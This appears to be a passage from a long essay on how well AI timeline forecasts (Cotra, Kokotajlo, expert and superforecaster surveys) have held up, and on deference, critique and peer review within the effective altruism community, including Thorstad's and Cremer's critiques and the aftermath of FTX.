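*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to one input. Cotra's model tracked effective computing power, which is the computing used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. She expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold, a difference that compounds to more than two hundredfold over five years. Her figures for spending and chip prices were close, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the real rate was about 200%.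 She had taken her estimate mainly from one paper on image recognition, adjusted it toward slower progress, and acknowledged that she had done very little research on the subject. With the measured figures, a later version of the model gives a date of about 2030.

Most people who copied "the 2050s" didn't pick up the warning that came with it. In *Dangers of deference* (2022), AI alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen explains that people who borrow an opinion don't get the details that produced it, so they can't tell how new evidence should change it. When better measurements of algorithms appeared, anyone who understood Cotra's model could have shortened their timelines immediately, but people who had only copied her date had to wait for her to change it.

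One reader of the article suspected that the date had never really depended on the figure for algorithms. If social pressure had settled what sounded reasonable, a better figure would have led to offsetting adjustments elsewhere. The reader couldn't say which account was right, but if this one is, people who deferred to Cotra were partly deferring to their own community's opinion.

Yudkowsky criticized the report when it came out. He expected AI sooner because he thought either existing methods would succeed early or researchers would find a new approach before the 2050s. His prediction of a shorter timeline has held up well so far, though no new approach of the kind he had in mind has appeared.

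Groups outside effective altruism mostly expected even slower progress. In a large 2023 survey, the typical AI researcher gave a 20% chance that machines would be able to do every job or task by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. Alexander (2023), in *Through a glass darkly*, found that an earlier round of the survey had looked accurate in 2016, but that respondents in the 2022 round often misjudged milestones that AI had already reached. He thought Metaculus forecasts had some predictive power but were volatile and may have overreacted to particular events.

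*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) offers the best recent comparison between experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records at prediction. The survey ran from April 20 to May 11. It set a high bar for AGI, which had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050, which implies only about a 40% chance by 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

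| Forecaster | When | What they were forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | AGI | 2050s |
| Cotra | 2022 | AGI | 2040 |
| Surveyed AI researchers | 2023 | Machines able to do every job or task | 20% by 2048, 80% by 2103 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
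| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Mid 2028 |

The median expert's date in 2026 is thus close to the one Cotra gave in 2020 and has since abandoned. Part of the gap between the experts and Kokotajlo comes from different definitions, since an AI could replace programmers long before it beats the best lawyers. No AI has yet met the institute's definition, so nobody can yet tell how accurate the 2050 date is.

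The panel's short-term forecasts have done badly, though. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long the tasks would take a human expert. When the survey opened, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% reliability. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which meant that more than four fifths of the growth the experts expected by December had already happened.

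Cotra, who now works at METR, has also underestimated AI capabilities. In January 2026 she made predictions for the year, and within weeks she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence, that the ones about software already felt "much too conservative". Her predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue.

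Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) records that he and two colleagues moved their dates later during 2025, and that he and one of them then moved theirs earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for the programming milestone in the table moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and the group's next update shortened its timelines slightly more. Every forecaster in the visualization who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They may all have been reacting to the same progress, but the person who compiled the dates also took other people's changes as evidence that he should change his own, so the agreement is partly due to deference.

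80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reviews some of the shared evidence, including AI revenue, METR's measurements and a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI, and gives four reasons why timelines could still be long. On the evidence so far, people who deferred to Kokotajlo have probably done better than those who relied on Cotra or the expert surveys. The timelines Yudkowsky gave in his early twenties were much too short.

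### Why good dates don't make good risk estimates

A risk estimate depends on when AI will have certain capabilities, what it would try to do with them, and whether people could stop it. A good record of predicting dates is very little evidence about the last two. For 2026, Cotra gave a 5% chance of AI that outperforms top human experts and a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control. Her record on benchmarks and revenue helps a reader judge the first number, but the difference between the two depends mostly on a judgment about control that she has had no chance to test.

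In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did but were more optimistic about it. About 70% of them thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 58% of the experts.

Forecasters can't build a track record on catastrophe as they can on dates. Ten more years without a disaster would be consistent with a 5% risk estimate, and with a 95% estimate too if the dangerous systems hadn't arrived yet. So the 2008 debate may be better evidence about Yudkowsky's risk estimate than his early dates are. It was about how AI would become dangerous, and so far AI has advanced much less suddenly, and with far more computing power, than he described.

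### Choosing research by deferring

Deferring also shaped what some researchers worked on. In 2016 Benson-Tilsen was working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. When people asked why, he said it would show what kinds of AI agent are possible and how to set their values. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), he wishes he had answered, "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and added that it seemed interesting and he knew some math. His original explanation was also true, but it obscured his main reason for choosing the topic.

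He thinks many people made similar choices, and that the field put too much into technical research and too little into what he calls social victory, meaning convincing everyone not to build AGI. He blames this on "distributed correlated failure, caused by deference". He thinks the group went wrong by copying Yudkowsky, even though he considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject.

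He doesn't think people have to stop deferring. Like Clarke, he asks them to say whom they defer to, so that a critic can raise the matter with Yudkowsky himself. He wishes people would do this when they say AGI is less than a decade away, a view he thinks is somewhat overconfident and less of a consensus than it appears.

Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory and AI risk since the early days of LessWrong, didn't think Yudkowsky's strategy had deserved so much trust. Yudkowsky had aimed to build safe AI with a small team, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to race. He had also overestimated how quickly people would solve problems such as decision theory, which remains unsolved about sixteen years later. Dai said these mistakes were obvious at the time and that he had argued against them. He wrote that anyone planning a career in AI safety could first have become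 expert enough to judge such questions.

Benson-Tilsen replied that each of them would take at least a career, and that he couldn't have mastered them when he was starting out. He also said he had told dozens of newcomers between 2016 and 2019 to stop trying so hard to defer. Dai suggested separating Yudkowsky's skill at explaining the strategic background, which he rated highly, from his skill at choosing a strategy, which people had trusted too much. That distinction seems useful for anyone deciding how far to follow a leader. The history is harder to settle, because nobody knows whether an earlier campaign against building AGI would have worked. Benson-Tilsen also credits Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to make such a campaign possible.

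### Advice to junior researchers

Newcomers hear that they should think for themselves, but also that they can't do so on every question. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, described in 2022 how he had formed his own views on AI safety, largely through conversations with other researchers. He had found the pressure to have such views stressful, but still thought they were worth developing, especially for doing good research. He didn't want newcomers to treat them as an entry requirement.

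Benson-Tilsen, who has mentored many newcomers, is less relaxed about deference. At workshops he watched them go from one established researcher to the next asking what was important to work on. In *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), he writes that he never found a way to make them see that they were downloading a consensus. He advises picking one question every month or year to start becoming an expert on, and deferring openly on the rest. In his view, someone who trusts Carol on a topic should tell critics to debate Carol, and should be able to say what would make them stop trusting her, such as a string of plausible arguments that later turned out to be wrong.

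A commenter on *Dangers of deference* argued that researchers who want to make new discoveries should be especially wary of deferring on the subject they plan to specialize in, because the habit is hard to break later and they may miss a flaw that everyone else has missed. The commenter thought they could still defer about what is worth looking into, but when someone they trust holds a surprising view, they should investigate it themselves before adopting it.

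Another commenter argued that delegating one's beliefs saves a lot of effort and probably makes them more accurate, provided one delegates to mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians. A student who followed that advice on AI timelines in 2022 would have relied on surveys of AI researchers and ended up with later dates than Kokotajlo's.

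## How well the community checks its leaders

A student who adopts Kokotajlo's dates or Christiano's probability also trusts that someone would have caught any serious mistake by now. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that effective altruists are well set up to catch such mistakes.

He was working at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford when he wrote in *Blog update* (2023) that he liked many things about effective altruism and had started his blog, *Reflective Altruism*, to discuss the views and practices he didn't like. His series there on how the movement forms its beliefs began in April 2023 and had ten parts by the end of 2025.

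### Thorstad's critique

Anyone can post on the EA Forum, but Thorstad observed that readers are much more likely to read and believe a few celebrities. He worried that too much trust in them lets false or poorly supported claims go unchallenged and makes opinion converge too early. It may also lead writers to cite a leader's opinion as though it were a research finding. He also asked whether people should keep amplifying leaders they suspect are wrong. He was previewing topics to discuss and did not count how many bad claims had gone unchallenged. People repeated Cotra's date without her warning, which fits his worry fairly well.

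Thorstad thinks money makes the problem worse. Funders can raise a subject's prestige by paying for university institutes and conference prizes. They draw in researchers who would otherwise have studied something other than AI risk. They can also unintentionally bias the conclusions, because they like work that agrees with them.

One of Thorstad's examples is a prize of up to $1.5 million for short arguments about AI risk, announced in September 2022 by the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the crypto exchange FTX. The fund offered its largest prizes for arguments that would greatly change its own probability estimates, so it was offering to pay people to disagree with it. But the fund chose the question, so the example supports Thorstad's point about topics better than his point about opinions.

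In the sixth part of *Epistemics*, Thorstad argues that claims most people find extraordinary, such as a very high risk of human extinction, need extraordinary evidence. He gives two examples of prominent people who fell short. Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, gave substantial weight to the idea that some UFO sightings involve amazing devices, built by secret groups on Earth or beyond it. He dismissed the usual explanation, that witnesses were mistaken, in a few lines. The other example is Yudkowsky's claim about the Bank of Japan. Thorstad adds that Scott Sumner, the economics blogger Yudkowsky had relied on, thought the figure of trillions of dollars excessive. (Sumner did believe that the bank's new policy had raised output, so he was rejecting the size of the claim more than its direction.)

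Both examples show leaders reasoning badly, but they are weaker evidence of how others responded. Thorstad doesn't show that many effective altruists came to believe Hanson about UFOs. Barnett's correction about Japan appeared on LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky helped found, so the community found that mistake, though only after the book had been out for more than five years.

Thorstad's remedy is partly to defer to other people. He suggests giving more weight to traditional scholarship than to work by untrained authors in less reliable formats, and he thinks the Japanese case shows the value of modesty toward professional economists. For AI risk, this brings back the problem of choosing the experts. Richard Chappell, another philosopher, also questioned who decides which claims are extraordinary, in reply to the tenth part of *Epistemics* (2025). Thorstad wants extensive argument before anyone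 gives a meaningful probability to certain optimistic claims about the far future. Chappell finds Thorstad's confidence that their probabilities are negligible just as hard to believe, and thinks that making only one side argue for its starting point is "stacking the deck".

### Academic journals and commissioned reviews

Thorstad would like more of the movement's research to go through academic peer review. A journal sends a paper to at least two anonymous specialists, who usually have doctorates and a record of publishing on the subject. They can recommend rejecting the paper, and they often ask for changes before the editor will accept it.

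Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) commissioned outside reviews of some of its reports. Thorstad thought these were much weaker checks. Reviewers had reasons to go easy, because the author usually knew who they were and the foundation paid them and sometimes published their reviews. They also couldn't block a report, and Thorstad had never heard of the foundation scrapping one after bad reviews. In a later forum comment, Thorstad recalled that some reviews had been unenthusiastic and that the foundation hadn't always acted on them.

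In 2021, Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy put the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and the foundation commissioned reviews of his report. One reviewer, David Thorstad, put the chance at about one in five million. Another, Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put it at 77% or more. Both men disagreed with Carlsmith under their own names. The reviews were public, so readers could see how far apart the reviewers were, whereas journals normally keep reviews confidential. But Carlsmith didn't need the reviewers' approval, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

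Thorstad's evidence that peer review works comes mostly from citations. Among medical research projects funded by the US government, those that reviewers scored higher produced more papers and citations. At four leading economics journals, papers with stronger referee recommendations later received more citations. These results show that reviewers can predict which work other academics will use, but not that they can tell which work is true. Reviewers could still predict citations in a field where everyone shared the same mistake.

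Academic journals also have trouble checking claims that their editors and referees don't want to discuss. One editor rejected Thorstad's paper criticizing some mathematical arguments about power-seeking AI, partly out of worry that publishing it would make the arguments look respectable. A referee for another paper complained that Thorstad had been too mild in writing that, under many assumptions, the value of reducing existential risk would be "far from astronomical". The referee thought only assumptions that made the value extremely small were worth considering, and Thorstad strengthened the wording. This pressure seems similar to the pressure he sees from funders, but in the opposite direction.

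### Cremer and Kemp

Carla Zoe Cremer raised a related concern in 2020, based on about five years in the movement. Effective altruist organizations often said they wanted "value-aligned" staff, but she couldn't find a clear public definition of the term. In practice it seemed to describe people who shared the movement's general outlook. Hiring them is efficient in the short run because it avoids a lot of argument, but she thought it also left too few people who would find an outside criticism plausible enough to investigate.

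In her account, the movement's admiration for intelligence makes this worse. Someone puzzled by a leader's decision may have spotted a mistake or misunderstood the decision, and they risk looking slow if they speak up. Small disagreements are welcome because they show critical thinking, but deeper ones can mark a person as someone who "doesn't get it". Leaders then hear little serious criticism while they continue to choose whom to hire and fund.

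Cremer also described how extreme forecasts could spread. Effective altruists treat each other as epistemic peers, so when one of them makes an extreme prediction, the others feel they should give it some weight, even if they might have dismissed it from a stranger. If many of them do this, the effect is much like an information cascade.

Cremer's best figures were about ethics. In the 2019 survey of the movement, 81% of respondents leaned toward consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by their results, compared with about 23% of professional philosophers. Cremer acknowledged that the effective altruists might be right, but thought selection, shared reading or groupthink could also explain the gap. She also acknowledged that she had little data on whether members think alike in other ways. Clarke's finding that several of the most trusted forecasters relied on similar assumptions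 is more direct evidence about AI.

Cremer also listed people whom members seemed to revere, including Yudkowsky, Christiano and Karnofsky, and noted that everyone who came to mind was a man. Two years later, respondents to Clarke's survey named Ajeya Cotra more often than any of them. One reader shared Cremer's worry about hero worship but found some of her evidence weak. She had quoted fans gushing over William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, in a question-and-answer session, and the reader took their remarks as ordinary politeness.

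In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the methods used to study existential risk weren't yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. They mainly criticized what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered the field's original and most influential one. They thought it mixed hopes for a technologically advanced future with its analysis of risk, so people with other values might see some of its recommendations as dangerous.

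The reaction to the paper became better known than its argument. Cremer announced it in a forum post also called *Democratising Risk*, where she wrote that she and Luke Kemp had gone through 28 versions and more than twenty reviewers, and had lost friends, collaborators and mentors. Some people, often senior scholars, had tried to stop them from publishing because it might offend funders. Others thanked them privately and asked not to be named. Cremer said the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. That observation is based on about twenty people, and she and Kemp were judging reviews of their own work.

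She admitted that she didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. Several funders replied in the thread that they weren't. One said he wouldn't hold the paper against its authors in any decision he made. Another wrote that whoever had predicted trouble didn't speak for Open Philanthropy, and that discouraging this kind of work could do real harm. MacAskill apologized for what the authors had gone through and offered to help fund critical work. If the funders meant what they said, the senior scholars had been discouraging criticism because they had guessed wrong about what funders wanted.

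Other readers thought the paper deserved some of its hostile reception. One said it covered too much and often asserted that arguments existed without making them. The same reader argued that funders may reasonably stop supporting people who keep making bad arguments, but acknowledged that funders would have to rely on their own assumptions to tell bad criticism from good criticism that contradicts those assumptions. Others in the thread objected to giving funders any such role and thought people should respond to bad ideas only with arguments.

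### After FTX

FTX went bankrupt on November 11, 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors and best-known members, and a jury later convicted him of defrauding his customers. The day after the bankruptcy, a forum user called for an independent investigation into whether leading effective altruists had known about the likely fraud. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of the movement's main organizations, eventually reported finding no evidence that anyone at the charity had known.

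*Time* magazine reported in March 2023 that several people had warned leaders about Bankman-Fried's conduct years earlier. MacAskill had written during the collapse that some of the public's goodwill toward Bankman-Fried came from ideas MacAskill had spent his career promoting, and that he was ashamed if that goodwill had helped to hide a fraud. In a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities soon after the collapse, most respondents still trusted the movement's organizations, but more than 30% said they had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders. Respondents were describing their own change in trust, since nobody had asked the same question before the collapse.

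In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer recalled saying on a podcast six months before FTX's bankruptcy that the movement had "a great hunger for and blindness to power". She hadn't known what Bankman-Fried was doing, but was arguing that the movement needed a humbler and less centralized structure. She had also listed reforms, separating those she thought the movement should hire someone to implement from those that needed more study first.

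About ten effective altruists made a longer case in *Doing EA Better*, which they published under a pseudonym in January 2023. Some of them had been worried since 2017, and the conversations behind the essay began in the summer before FTX failed. They described a forum comment that had given good reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried. Readers voted it down heavily, and its author eventually deleted it. Like Cremer, they thought "value-aligned" had come to mean accepting a package of orthodox views. They later posted the section that makes this argument separately, as *What actually is "value-alignment"?*

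Promises that critics would be safe didn't reassure them. Another extract, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique and very not*, pointed out that grantmakers had similar backgrounds and opinions and that few, if any, deep criticisms got funded. When someone asked for examples of work that fear had suppressed, they replied that there would be few, because people hadn't published the work. That's fair, but it means a shortage of examples can't count against their claim. An anonymous survey asking members what they had decided not to publish, and why, would be more informative.

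Thorstad's experience doesn't support the harshest account of how effective altruists treat their critics. He started his blog while working at an institute closely tied to the movement, effective altruists invited him to speak at their conferences, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports a lot of AI safety work, paid for part of his research on power-seeking AI. A philosopher who admired the blog complained instead about how leading organizations responded to Thorstad's strong argument against the movement's few numerical models of the value of preventing extinction. As far as the philosopher could tell, they had briefly acknowledged the argument and then carried on without producing better models.

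After FTX failed, the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that people at the Future Fund could predict threats to humanity, since hardly any of them had foreseen the threat to the fund itself, although they were as close to it as anyone could be. This seems too quick. Bankman-Fried was hiding what he did, and professional investors with a great deal of money at stake missed it as well. Cotra's reasoning about timelines, by contrast, was public, and anyone with enough patience could look for the mistake. People also mainly needed honesty from Bankman-Fried and good judgment from Cotra. Bankman-Fried wasn't among the leading names in Clarke's survey, taken the month before FTX failed.

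How people handled the warnings about Bankman-Fried is more relevant. Someone who heard a bad story about him could assume that people closer to him had looked into it and were satisfied. The student makes much the same assumption about a famous risk estimate. The bankruptcy showed within a few days that the people who trusted Bankman-Fried had been wrong, but a bad estimate of extinction risk could go uncorrected for decades.

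### Checking a claim from the bottom up

*Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics* describes its author's past doubts about whether anyone had properly vetted the movement's main ideas, such as AI being a major existential risk, or whether they had simply caught on. The author got to know more of the movement's leaders, especially after joining Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, and was increasingly impressed by how they made decisions. This is useful testimony from someone who has watched them work. But someone who thought the leaders careless would have been less likely to take the job, and most people who defer to them will never observe them as closely.

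In 2021, Karnofsky described a thorough way to check a claim. In a "minimal-trust investigation", you stop relying on other people's judgment and work through the case for and against the claim yourself, ideally until you can keep up with experts on that narrow question. One of his examples was whether insecticide-treated bed nets are a cheap way to prevent malaria deaths. Checking this meant reading the original trials and asking whether their results still held, since people might not sleep under the nets and mosquitoes might have become resistant to the insecticide.

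Such investigations take so long that Karnofsky can do very few. He estimated that about 99% of his beliefs depend on some kind of trust, and he values the investigations partly because they help him decide whom to trust about everything else.

Effective altruists can find mistakes that academic journals miss. David Roodman, working for Open Philanthropy, reviewed the research on whether prison reduces crime and reran the analysis in several published studies. He found serious problems in most of the ones he could reproduce. A similar check of Cotra's 2020 report could have found that its figure for algorithmic progress was weak.

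One forum commenter argued that credentials would have been a poor guide to GiveWell in 2011, because anyone who relied on them would have preferred Charity Navigator, which had ten years of experience, to a new organization with no background in the field. Another replied that they did care about credentials and had trusted GiveWell anyway, partly because Charity Navigator didn't try to estimate cost-effectiveness. Outsiders could read GiveWell's evidence and compare the two organizations. For AI risk there are no trials to read, and someone who checks every step of an argument for catastrophe still has to judge what systems that don't exist yet would do.

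Open Philanthropy has paid outsiders to challenge its views on AI risk. The Future Fund's essay contest ended when FTX collapsed, so in 2023 Open Philanthropy ran its own, with $225,000 in prizes for essays on when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. One of the two top prizes went to an essay arguing that long-term interest rates would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. A second-prize essay put the chance of AI systems being deceptive by default below 1%. Open Philanthropy gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which superforecasters rated the danger from AI much lower than specialists did. It called the results the best recent challenge to its own position. The judges said they didn't endorse everything in the winning essays, and they didn't report whether any of it had changed the foundation's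 estimates.
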